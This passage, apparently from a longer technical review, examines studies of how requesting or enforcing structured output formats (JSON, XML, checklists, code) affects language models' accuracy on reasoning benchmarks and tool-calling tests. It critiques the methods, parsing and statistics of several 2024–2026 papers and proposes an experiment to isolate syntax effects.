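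Scores in JSON mode were especially low on Last Letter because GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply. JSON mode allows this because it ensures valid JSON but not adherence to a schema, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide. When Tam and colleagues tested the newer GPT-4o-mini with a setting that enforces the schema, it scored 86.1 on Last Letter, compared with 76.0 in JSON mode and 83.1 in free text. On GSM8K, its score with that setting was still about three points lower than in free text.

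On classification tasks, where a model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced errors.

Kurt replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding. Kurt mainly objected that the free-text and JSON prompts weren't comparable. LLaMA-3-8B had scored under 10% on Last Letter in JSON mode, and Kurt traced the result to a prompt that said "You must use the tool" but neither described a tool nor mentioned JSON.

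Kurt also disputed the parsing. Tam and colleagues had extracted the final answers with Claude 3 Haiku, which they called a "perfect text parser". Kurt scored one set of their stored free-text replies in three ways. A strict text pattern gave 35% correct, Claude's extraction 57%, and a handful of looser patterns 61%. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E".

Kurt then reran all three reasoning tasks on LLaMA-3-8B with new prompts:

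| Task | Without constrained decoding | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concludes that structured generation improves performance, but the differences are small. The four-point gap on Last Letter amounts to six of 150 questions. The schema also helped by allowing only four capital letters as the answer. More importantly, both Last Letter scores come from a prompt that asks for JSON, so they measure what constrained decoding adds to that request, whereas Tam and colleagues were mostly measuring how much the request itself lowers performance. Kurt's rerun does establish that a clear prompt with a worked example prevents the collapse on Last Letter.

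*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024), an independent rerun, found that structured outputs lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on some tasks, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax*, published in April 2026, measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of constrained decoding. Models answered each question in free text, then with a prompt that asked for a format, then with the same prompt and constrained decoding. The study covered ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Its three reasoning tests were MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

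Because each question has a result in both formats, the study could use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the two results differ. An example from Fan's paper shows how it works. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in free text and in JSON:

| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in free text** | 118 | 10 |
| **Wrong in free text** | 3 | 2 |

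The 120 problems with the same result in both formats say nothing about which is better. If format made no difference, each of the other 13 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction, is:

**p = 2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ = 0.092**

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 13 tosses. Opus scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, but the result isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

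*The Format Tax* ran this test on 144 combinations of open-weight model, task, format and decoding method. Format had a significant effect in 76 of them, and the structured format was worse in 72 of those. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. The effect was most consistent in mathematics, with 40 significant losses in 48 comparisons. Only seven of the 48 GPQA comparisons were significant, but GPQA has 198 questions, so a loss of a few points is hard to detect.

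Most of the drop in performance came from asking for a format in the prompt, even when nothing enforced it. A direct comparison of prompting and enforcement found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations, and 36 of those 39 showed it with the prompt alone. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points, and enforcing the syntax lowered them by another 1.6. A better decoder could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

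For JSON in mathematics, however, enforcement mattered more. The table shows how far each open-weight model's MATH-500 score moved from its free-text score.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
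| Nemotron-3-Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The mean loss is 6.6 points when the prompt requests JSON and 11.0 when the decoder also enforces it, so enforcement accounts for about 40% of the larger loss. One commercial model, GPT-5.4-nano, had almost no trouble with enforced JSON but lost 59 points on MATH-500 with enforced XML. There, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

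About a third of the apparent loss in mathematics came from errors in extracting the answers. The study first extracted the MATH-500 answers with a fixed program, which often missed correct answers inside the markup. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

The rest seems to be connected with the length of the reasoning. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer than the free-text one, and least likely to when the lengths were similar. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that asking for a format often makes the model cut its reasoning short.

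Formatted output hardly lowered the scores of newer commercial models. When a format was requested in the prompt but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average over free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Much of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have led the models to work through the constraints more carefully.

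### Separating the format from the content it asks for

A long JSON schema specifies content as well as format. Fan's full schema requires the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe a strategy, verify each step and suggest another method of checking the answer. Fan therefore wrote a prose prompt that requests the same content under plain headings. The difference in performance between this prompt and a short "think step by step" prompt measures the effect of the extra content, and the difference between this prompt and the JSON prompt measures the effect of the format.

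The scores below are percentages on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Free text | Matched prose | JSON, full schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The extra content seems to lower Haiku's score by 8 points and the JSON format by another 28. But the output limit was 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached it in 49% of its JSON replies. Haiku's solutions were long even in free text, with a median of 665 tokens against Sonnet's 94 on problems that both Claude models solved. With the extra fields to fill as well, Haiku often hit the limit before it reached the answer.

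Fan reports no parse failures, but a truncated JSON object can't be valid. When a reply didn't parse, Fan's program took the last number in the text as the answer, which in a truncated reply would often be an intermediate result. Of the 49 truncated replies, 45 were marked wrong.

Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased Haiku's JSON score to 84.0%, which is 4.7 points below free text and 3.3 points above the matched prose prompt under the original limit. The 28-point gap is therefore not good evidence that JSON syntax interferes with Haiku's reasoning.

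GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence because it never reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score by only about two points. It still scored 19.3 points lower in JSON than with the matched prose prompt, which requested the same content, so something about producing the structured reply made its answers worse.

Fan also varied the size of the schema. The light version has one field for reasoning and one for the answer, the medium version breaks the reasoning into steps, and the full version is the one described above.

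| Model | Free text | Light | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

None of these models lost more than a point with the light schema, so JSON itself hardly lowered their scores. The larger schemas add content and prompt length as well as nesting, and Fan notes that the experiment can't separate these factors.

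### Why the two 2026 papers disagree on Haiku 4.5

*The Format Tax* found no loss for Haiku 4.5 in JSON. Fan, writing in June 2026, reports a loss of 36 points for the same model. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | *The Format Tax* | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, competition mathematics | 100, hardest level only |
| JSON fields | Reasoning and answer | Seven main fields, most with subfields |
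| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Free-text score | 91.8 | 88.7 |
| JSON score | 92.9 | 52.5 |

Schema size and the output limit explain nearly all of the disagreement. In Fan's experiment too, Haiku did slightly better in JSON than in free text when the schema had two fields. With the full schema and the higher limit, its JSON score came within five points of its free-text score.

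Harder problems probably contributed less, because Haiku did almost as well on them in free text. They could still have had an indirect effect, since they need longer solutions, which are more likely to reach the limit.

The remaining gap of 4.7 points is about five problems out of 100. Even if the two formats gave different results on only five problems, and JSON did worse on all five, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. *The Format Tax*, with 500 problems, had a better chance of detecting a loss of that size, but it found a small gain.

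### Strong models and easier tasks

Fan argues that structured output lowers scores only slightly when a model has spare capacity, and more when the task already stretches it. Sonnet's original scores fit this account because they were about the same in every format. But when Fan reran the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores with free text and the smaller schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, not to the format. However, if a change in the service lowered only the full-schema score, the format changes Sonnet's score by about 30 points on the updated service.

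The evidence for Opus 4.7 is suggestive at most. Neither its 5.3-point loss on AIME nor its 4-point loss on GPQA was significant. Combining the two tests gives a *p*-value of 0.024, but Fan labels this analysis exploratory. Adding a third, much harder test, on which scores in the two formats were almost the same, raises the *p*-value to 0.17.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested the model on eight datasets in three data formats (JSON, XML and YAML), using five versions of the instructions that gave it roles such as teacher, chef and detective. They combined McNemar's tests across these versions and looked for effects of both the format and the instructions.

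Yuan and colleagues counted each of their 24 pairs of dataset and format twice, once at a significance threshold of 0.05 and once at 0.1. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 pairs at the stricter threshold and three at the looser one, about as many as chance would produce. One of the effects was a gain, from 94.0% to 97.7% on Last Letter in YAML.

This agrees with Fan's results for the light schema. Yuan and colleagues also used just two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and GPT-4o scored above 88% in free text on four of the eight datasets, so it had little difficulty with either the format or many of the questions. Some of the tests were also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. On a set of 40 questions about computer operations, GPT-4o scored eight points higher in JSON than in free text, but the difference wasn't significant.

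The same method found clear effects in some other models. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% in free text and 85.9% in JSON, while o3, a reasoning model, showed no effect on any of the three datasets it was tested on. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on GSM8K, counting only questions where its output was valid. The main result therefore applies to GPT-4o with a small schema and doesn't show that format is harmless in general.

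For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the conclusion depended on how Yuan and colleagues handled replies that didn't parse. The model scored 3 points lower in JSON when they excluded those replies, which was not a significant difference, and 17 points lower when they counted them as wrong, which was highly significant.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a structured reply interferes with reasoning, the model can instead solve the problem in free text and then convert its solution to the required format. Tam and colleagues tested this approach, called delayed formatting, in 2024 with a separate prompt for each step. Most models scored almost the same as in free text, although LLaMA-3-8B made some conversion errors.

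*The Format Tax* provides the strongest evidence. Its second prompt specified the same format as the one-step version, so the two versions differed mainly in when the formatting took place. Delayed formatting significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points, enough to bring most open-weight models back to their free-text scores or above. However, delayed formatting requires a second call to the model, which roughly doubles the number of tokens.

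Reasoning models do something similar within one call by working through the problem in a hidden section before writing the visible reply. Turning on this hidden reasoning improved results in 43 of the same 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

Fan asked for both stages in a single reply. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. But the delayed version also used a much smaller schema, with three main fields. In the schema experiment, Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no delay. Its improvement here may therefore come from the smaller schema, and it is unclear how much the delay contributed.

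The opposite of delayed formatting is an interface that stops the model from writing anything before the structured answer. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini with forced function calling, which makes the model reply with a tool call. The tool did nothing except receive the answer.

| Form of the reply | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| JSON, full schema | 34% | 852 |
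| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When the call was forced, the model wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and its score fell to 10%. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so in only eight of 100 replies and scored 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its call, scored 88%, about the same as in free text. The drop to 10% therefore comes from losing the chance to reason before the call, and Fan attributes it to the interface rather than the format.

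A function call can also include the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a function with one parameter for its reasoning and another for the answer. It scored 96.0% on GSM8K, compared with 95.4% when it answered in free text. GSM8K is much easier than Fan's problems, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Yuan's result shows that function calling doesn't have to lower accuracy.

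### From mathematics to tool calls

These experiments confirm that a format can lower accuracy even when the output parses. But the size of the loss doesn't carry over to tool calls, and *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to function calling. A solution to a competition problem can take hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which the model has to fit into JSON fields, while the Berlin call needs only a tool name and one value copied from the request. Models are also trained specifically to write tool calls through their native interface, but not necessarily to solve mathematics problems inside JSON.

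Most of the mathematics experiments compare JSON with free text, which lets the model reason at any length. A test such as T-Eval's Plan instead compares JSON with a list of actions written one per line, which leaves no more room for reasoning than JSON does. If JSON lowers scores mainly by cutting reasoning short, the line format could lower them as much, and the gap between the two would be small even though both scores were lower than they would be with free text.

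The results are most relevant to tool-use tests that forbid any text before the call. In these tests, the model can't write out the reasoning it needs to choose the first of six dependent actions or to work out a value the user never states, so a low score on such items may reflect that restriction. The restriction matters less for requests like the one about the loaded die, where the question contains all the values and the tool does the arithmetic.

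## Controlled experiments comparing JSON tool calls with plain text

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, October 2025) compared JSON with plain text by having ten models choose tools for the same user messages in both formats. The models were right 69.1% of the time with native function calling, which uses JSON, and 87.5% of the time with a plain-text checklist.

But the two conditions differed in more than syntax. A 2026 replication found a smaller gain that varied widely between models. In a newer experiment, models used the same tools through JSON-style calls and through text commands, and neither format had a consistent advantage.

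### How the checklist works

Natural Language Tools (NLT) replaces the tool call with a checklist. The prompt gives the model's role, the purpose of the search, the tools with their descriptions, and a template for the reply. The model writes a line of reasoning, then the name of every tool followed by YES or NO, and ends with "Assessment finished." A parser finds the tools marked YES, and the software runs them. A separate component, such as a second model, then answers the user.

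One of the two test scenarios is customer service at a fictional music venue, with seven tools. In one message, a customer mentions the venue's Instagram post, asks whether the website lists upcoming events, and asks about a student discount. A correct reply would be:

```
Thinking: They mention a post, the website, events and a discount.
Recap of previous conversation -- NO
Website information -- YES
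Recent social media posts -- YES
Available discounts -- YES
List of upcoming events -- YES
Past Purchases -- NO
Talk to a Human -- NO
Assessment finished.
```

With native function calling, the model would call four functions instead, such as `check_available_discounts`. None of the functions takes any arguments.

### The experiment and its results

Johnson and colleagues varied three factors: output format (native calls or NLT), scenario (customer service or mental health support), and prompt wording (the original or a rewording by GPT-5-nano). Each scenario had 16 invented messages, and each model answered every message five times with each combination of format and prompt wording, for 640 trials per model and 6,400 in total. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected tools.

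All ten models did better with NLT. GPT-5 rose from 85.9% to 92.2%, Kimi K2 from 39.7% to 90.0%, and Llama 4 Scout from 38.4% to 71.9%. Without Kimi K2 and Scout, the average gain falls from 18.4 points to 12.5. The gain was 21.2 points with the original prompts and 15.4 with the reworded ones, so it didn't depend on one carefully written prompt.

The test has only 32 different messages, so each is worth about three points. GPT-5's gain equals getting two more messages right. Repeating a message shows how consistently a model handles it, but gives little information about how the model would handle new ones.

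### What differed besides syntax

Johnson and colleagues describe NLT as a way to separate choosing tools from answering the user, and contrast it with native calling, in which one model does both. But the prompts in their appendix don't differ in this respect. In both conditions, the model only has to choose tools, and both prompts ask it to write its reasoning first. Models may have ignored that request more often when making native calls. (In Fan's mathematics experiment, forced function calling removed the visible reasoning altogether, but the NLT study didn't force calls.)

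Several other things did change:

| | Native calls | NLT |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | In the prompt and again in the function definitions | In the prompt only |
| Tools named in the reply | Only those to call | All of them, each with YES or NO |
| When to choose a tool | If its topic is "clearly mentioned" | If its topic comes up or is relevant |
| Template for the reply | None in the prompt | A complete one |

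The rule for choosing a tool could affect scores by itself. In one message, a customer complains that lawn seats sound expensive and wishes there were a way to lower the cost. The expected answer is the discount tool, but a model that follows the native prompt literally might not call it, because the customer never mentions discounts. The native prompt's stricter rule may also prevent unnecessary calls on other messages, so its net effect is unknown.

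In the reworded customer-service version, the native prompt also mistakenly gives the tool for recalling an earlier conversation the website tool's description. Six of the 16 messages require one of these two tools. The mistake probably isn't the main source of NLT's advantage, because that advantage was larger with the original prompts.

Another difference is that NLT runs in prompt mode. The earlier results from *MCPVerse* suggest that leaving the native interface doesn't generally help. DeepSeek-V3-0324 gained 16 points with NLT, but on *MCPVerse*, prompt mode lowered its score from 46.8 to 45.8 when it had few tools to choose from, and from 32.2 to 24.9 when it had many. The tasks are different, but these results make it more likely that DeepSeek's gain came from the checklist or the wording of its prompt than from prompt mode itself.

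### Five proposed explanations

Johnson and colleagues suggest five reasons for the gain, which their experiment can't separate:

1. **Less formatting.** The model doesn't have to spend capacity on JSON syntax.
2. **Fewer tasks at once.** The model chooses tools without also having to answer the user.
3. **A closer match to training.** Models learn mostly from ordinary language, and tool calls are a small part of their training.
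4. **A decision on every tool.** The model has to write each tool's name just before deciding on it, so it is less likely to overlook one.
5. **A shorter prompt.** NLT used 563 input tokens per trial on average, compared with 1,070 for native calls.

The formatting explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, because a function call without arguments contains very little syntax. The second explanation doesn't fit the appendix prompts, which ask only for tool selection in both conditions. The plain-text prompt is shorter partly because the native condition, by design, describes every tool twice.

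If the third explanation is right, open-weight models should gain more than closed models, because their developers typically train them less on tool calls. Open-weight models did gain 26.1 points, compared with 10.6 for closed models, but much of that difference comes from Kimi K2's 50-point gain, which disappeared in the replication.

The fourth explanation has some direct support. A checklist should help most with messages that need more than one tool. Fourteen of the 32 messages do, and models failed on these more often with native calls than with NLT. But a checklist can also be written in JSON, so this explanation isn't a reason to avoid JSON.

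The approach would also be harder to use in a typical tool-use test. A YES beside a tool's name doesn't specify arguments, such as Berlin as the location for a property search, so the reply would need extra lines for them. The study didn't test such replies or conversations with several turns. The checklist would also need a decision for every tool, so a model with 100 tools would have to write 100 decisions even if it needed only one tool.

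### The 2026 replication

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. They wrote their own test program, took the messages and prompts from the original paper, and ran the models through their company's platform in January and February 2026. Accuracy was 62.3% with NLT and 47.4% with native calls, a gain of 14.9 percentage points.

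Eleven of the 14 models did better with NLT. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 points lower with NLT, although its data were incomplete.

Much of the average gain depends on how the study scored failed runs. Somma and colleagues normally calculated accuracy only over valid replies, but if at least 70 of the 80 trials in a condition ended in an error, they set its accuracy to zero.

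This rule affected two models. Mistral 7B has no native tool calling, and all 320 of its native trials failed. Qwen3-VL failed in 307 of its 320 native trials. Its 13 valid replies would have given it an accuracy of 60.7%, but with so few replies that figure is hardly more informative than a zero.

Without these two models, accuracy in the published results is 64.9% with NLT and 55.5% with native calls, so the gain shrinks to 9.4 points. The same two models account for 627 of the 755 errors with native calls. The paper reports 93% fewer errors with NLT, but the reduction is 60% for the other 12 models.

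A score of zero makes sense for a developer who needs to know whether Mistral 7B works through a native interface. It doesn't show that Mistral is bad at producing JSON, because a model can fail through that interface just from lack of support. The original study left such models out of its comparison. Asking them for JSON in prompt mode would be a fairer way to include them.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest gain, from 18.8% with native calls to 61.9% with NLT, and it had no recorded errors in either condition. In the original study it scored 85.3% with native calls. The low figure is probably due to the test program never registering a native call from Claude. Six of the 32 messages need no tool, so such a program would report an accuracy of 6/32, or 18.75%. Somma and colleagues suspect the way the model was connected. If Claude is also excluded, the average gain falls to about six points.

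The rule for valid replies can favor native calls too. gpt-oss-120b scored 49.0% with native calls and 42.6% with NLT, but these scores exclude 54 native trials and 21 NLT trials that ended in errors. Counting those trials as wrong answers would put both scores at about 40%.

Seven models have scores for both native calls and NLT in both studies:

| Model | Native, 2025 | NLT, 2025 | Native, 2026 | NLT, 2026 |
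|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 18.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 69.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.6 | 82.5 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5-nano gained at least five points in both studies, which is reasonable evidence that the NLT package helps some models. The size of the effect is much less certain. Kimi K2's native score rose by 28 points between the studies, while its NLT score fell by 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro's native score hardly changed, but its NLT score halved. Both studies used the same messages, so differences in the test programs or in the services that hosted the models probably caused much of this variation.

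Somma and colleagues attribute the small or negative gains of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to training on structured tool calls. That may be true, but both models had gained from NLT in 2025, Gemini by 12 points, so training alone can't explain why the same model later did worse with it.

### ToolScan's comparison of format errors

*ToolScan*, the Salesforce benchmark from 2024, includes an older comparison in which tools do take arguments. It runs 150 queries about subjects such as films, patents and spaceflight with and without JSON output. The sample prompt asks for an action followed by an "Action Input" with the arguments in braces. This is presumably the version without JSON; the paper doesn't print the JSON prompt.

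The score was the share of calls with a valid format, so higher is better. In the main results, GPT-4 scored 1.00, Mistral-7B 0.23 and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 0.11. However, the printed formula divides the number of malformed calls by the maximum number of steps, not by the number of calls. A model that is allowed ten steps but stops after four calls, all malformed, would therefore score 0.6.

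The models made more format errors with JSON, so their replies parsed less often. This doesn't show that they chose worse tools or arguments. The researchers mention, without giving figures, that other scores also fell. Those scores could have fallen simply because malformed calls used up some of the allowed steps.

The researchers didn't test their idea that JSON's extra tokens cause the loss. They could do so by adding meaningless tokens to the plain-text replies until they are as long as the JSON ones. If length is the cause, the plain-text scores should fall to the same level.

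### Matched tools with arguments

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) provides a closer comparison for calls with arguments. One interface follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, in which each tool has a name and an argument schema. The other is a command-line interface, where the model writes a text command with options, as a person would in a terminal. The Berlin call might then be `search_property --place Berlin`.

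Both interfaces offer the same actions, and once the program has decoded a reply, it applies the same checks and runs the same code. Shi and colleagues tested six models in simulated environments on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science problems (ScienceWorld). Each cell gives the score with text commands, then with JSON-style calls.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
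|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Commands did better in ten of the 18 comparisons and JSON-style calls in eight. The average format effect is −1.6 points, or +0.5 without Qwen3-14B's result on ALFWorld. These results provide no evidence of a general penalty for JSON.

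The effect can still be large for a particular model and task. Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower with JSON-style calls on ALFWorld, but 4.9 points higher on WebShop. It could evidently write JSON-style calls, so a single test in one format would not reliably measure its ability.

The format also changed which actions the models chose. Among Qwen3-14B's readable replies on WebShop, the share of clicks was 6 percentage points higher with JSON-style calls, and the share of searches was 6 points lower. Across all models and environments, 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs diverged at some point, most often because the model chose a different action. Two runs in the same format can also diverge, so this figure is an upper limit on how often the format caused runs to diverge.

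The two complete interfaces differ in how they describe the tools, how the model writes its calls, and how they report results. Shi and colleagues therefore took fixed points in the tasks and switched these three parts independently, giving eight combinations. This comes closest to measuring the effect of the output format alone.

At these fixed points, the output form sometimes had a large effect on whether the model could express an action correctly. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, the failure rate differed by 84.4 points between the two forms, but its scores with the complete interfaces differed by only 4.5 points. The larger gap is an average that includes mixed combinations, such as tools described in one style and calls written in the other, so much of the effect may come from the mismatch rather than from either syntax.

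Shi and colleagues also tested a method similar to delayed formatting. The model first chose an action and then wrote it in the required format. If the formatting failed, the model could correct it but could not change the action. With JSON-style calls, Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 9.0 points on ALFWorld, 4.4 on WebShop and 5.3 on ScienceWorld. With commands, it gained 1.5, 0.8 and 6.7. Errors in writing the call may therefore have lowered this model's JSON scores by several points, even on ALFWorld, where it had scored higher with JSON than with commands. Part of the gain could also come from choosing the action in a separate step.

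*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) compared JSON with YAML, which uses indentation and needs fewer brackets and quotation marks. Models did better when they wrote their calls in JSON, and worst when both the input and the output were in YAML. Familiarity may matter more than the amount of punctuation. In pilot runs by Kutschka and Geiger, models asked for a less common notation after an "Action Input" label tended to write JSON anyway.

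### An experiment that would isolate syntax

An experiment could separate the two main changes in NLT's replies, plain-text syntax and a decision on every tool, by testing all four combinations. Suppose a customer asks only about discounts, and there are three tools:

| | Names only the tools to call | Gives a decision on every tool |
|---|---|---|
| **JSON** | A: `["discounts"]` | B: `{"website": false, "discounts": true, "human": false}` |
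| **Lines** | C: `discounts` | D: `website: NO`, `discounts: YES`, `human: NO` |

The format effect is A minus C for short replies and B minus D for checklists. The checklist effect is B minus A in JSON and D minus C in lines.

NLT's published gain compares D with native function calling, *N*. If each letter stands for the accuracy of that version, then:

**D − N = (D − C) + (C − A) + (A − N)**

The three terms are the effects of using a checklist, replacing JSON with lines, and leaving the native interface. The checklist alone could account for the total of 18.4 points. Replacing JSON with lines could even have lowered accuracy, with the checklist more than making up for the loss.

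All four versions would have to run in prompt mode on the same model and host. Each prompt should describe every tool once, give the same rule for choosing tools, and include a reply template. The model should write a line of reasoning before its answer in every version, and the researchers should check that it does. The parsers should accept the same small errors and convert every reply to a list of tools in the same format before scoring. Reporting parse failures separately would show whether a format changes which tools the model chooses or only how many replies can be parsed.

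Existing studies fill the cells unevenly:

- **Native calls and D:** Johnson and colleagues and Somma and colleagues tested both, without arguments.
- **A and C:** T-Eval's Plan test compares the two, but its JSON version needs two kinds of quotation marks. *ToolScan* makes a similar comparison and gives results only for format errors. Shi and colleagues have the best-controlled version, with text commands in place of labelled lines.
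- **B:** None of these studies tests a JSON reply that includes a decision on every tool.

Testing cell B would take little more than a new prompt and parser for the existing NLT messages. If B scored as well as D, plain text would have no advantage over JSON once the model had to consider every tool, and a benchmark could use a JSON checklist. If B scored well below D, the syntax would matter even with a checklist.

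The experiment should then add tools with arguments, which give the model more quotation marks and nesting to get wrong in JSON. In B and D, the model would write the arguments after each tool it selects.

It would also need many more requests. Suppose the line format is right and JSON is wrong on 10% of requests, and the reverse happens on 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this five-point difference with McNemar's test at the 0.05 level, researchers would need about 470 different requests, almost 15 times as many as in the NLT study.

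## Controlled experiments on code and compact notations

JSON could lower scores because its quotation marks, braces and escape characters are hard for any model to write, or because a model does best in the notation it saw most in training. Comparing JSON with plain lines of text can't separate these explanations, because plain lines have less punctuation and are also common in ordinary text.

Tests with code and compact notations better separate the effects of punctuation and familiarity. Python is about as strict as JSON, and models have seen a lot of it in training. Newer notations such as TOON and TRON are shorter than JSON but presumably rare in training data. If punctuation is the problem, models should do well in the compact notations. If familiarity matters more, they should do well in code and badly in the compact notations. The results mostly fit the familiarity explanation, but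 code also gives a model loops and variables, and it is often sent inside a JSON string, which causes additional errors.

### CodeAct: single calls and longer tasks

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) proposed CodeAct, a method in which the model acts by writing Python. The paper compared CodeAct with JSON and plain text on 17 models, all now several generations old. In the first experiment, each question needed only one call, so the models had no opportunity to use loops or variables in their code.

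Code gave the best score for eight models, JSON for five and text for four. The five that did best in JSON were all closed models, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their developers had trained them to use JSON. Llama-2-13B, one of the eight open models, was right 38.1% of the time in code and 8.5% in JSON. But it also scored 37.3% in text, so its low JSON score could equally mean that JSON is hard for a weak model.

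The second experiment used 82 longer tasks, such as planning a trip, that typically need several calls to several tools. Here the model could write full programs. The results for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 show how much this changed:

| | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 76.7 | 82.7 | 73.4 |
| Longer tasks | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

Writing tool calls as code lowered GPT-4's score by six points on single calls but raised it by 22 points on longer tasks. The gain therefore came from what a script can do, such as repeat a search for every city on a list or pass one tool's result to the next, rather than from Python's syntax for a call.

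The test's turn limit also favored code. A run ended after ten turns, and each turn could hold either an action or an answer. A model that made one call per turn could not finish a task that needed ten calls, because it had no turn left for the answer. GPT-4 averaged 5.5 turns in code and 7.6 in JSON, so some of its JSON runs may have reached the limit.

### Fourteen models on BFCL

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared native JSON calls with programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that makes the calls. They used 309 items from BFCL, most of which need one call or a few independent ones. In the code condition, the prompt contains a Python module with one function for each tool, and the model's program imports and calls these functions. The functions only return their arguments, which the scorer compares with the reference.

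| Model | JSON | Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | −19.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |
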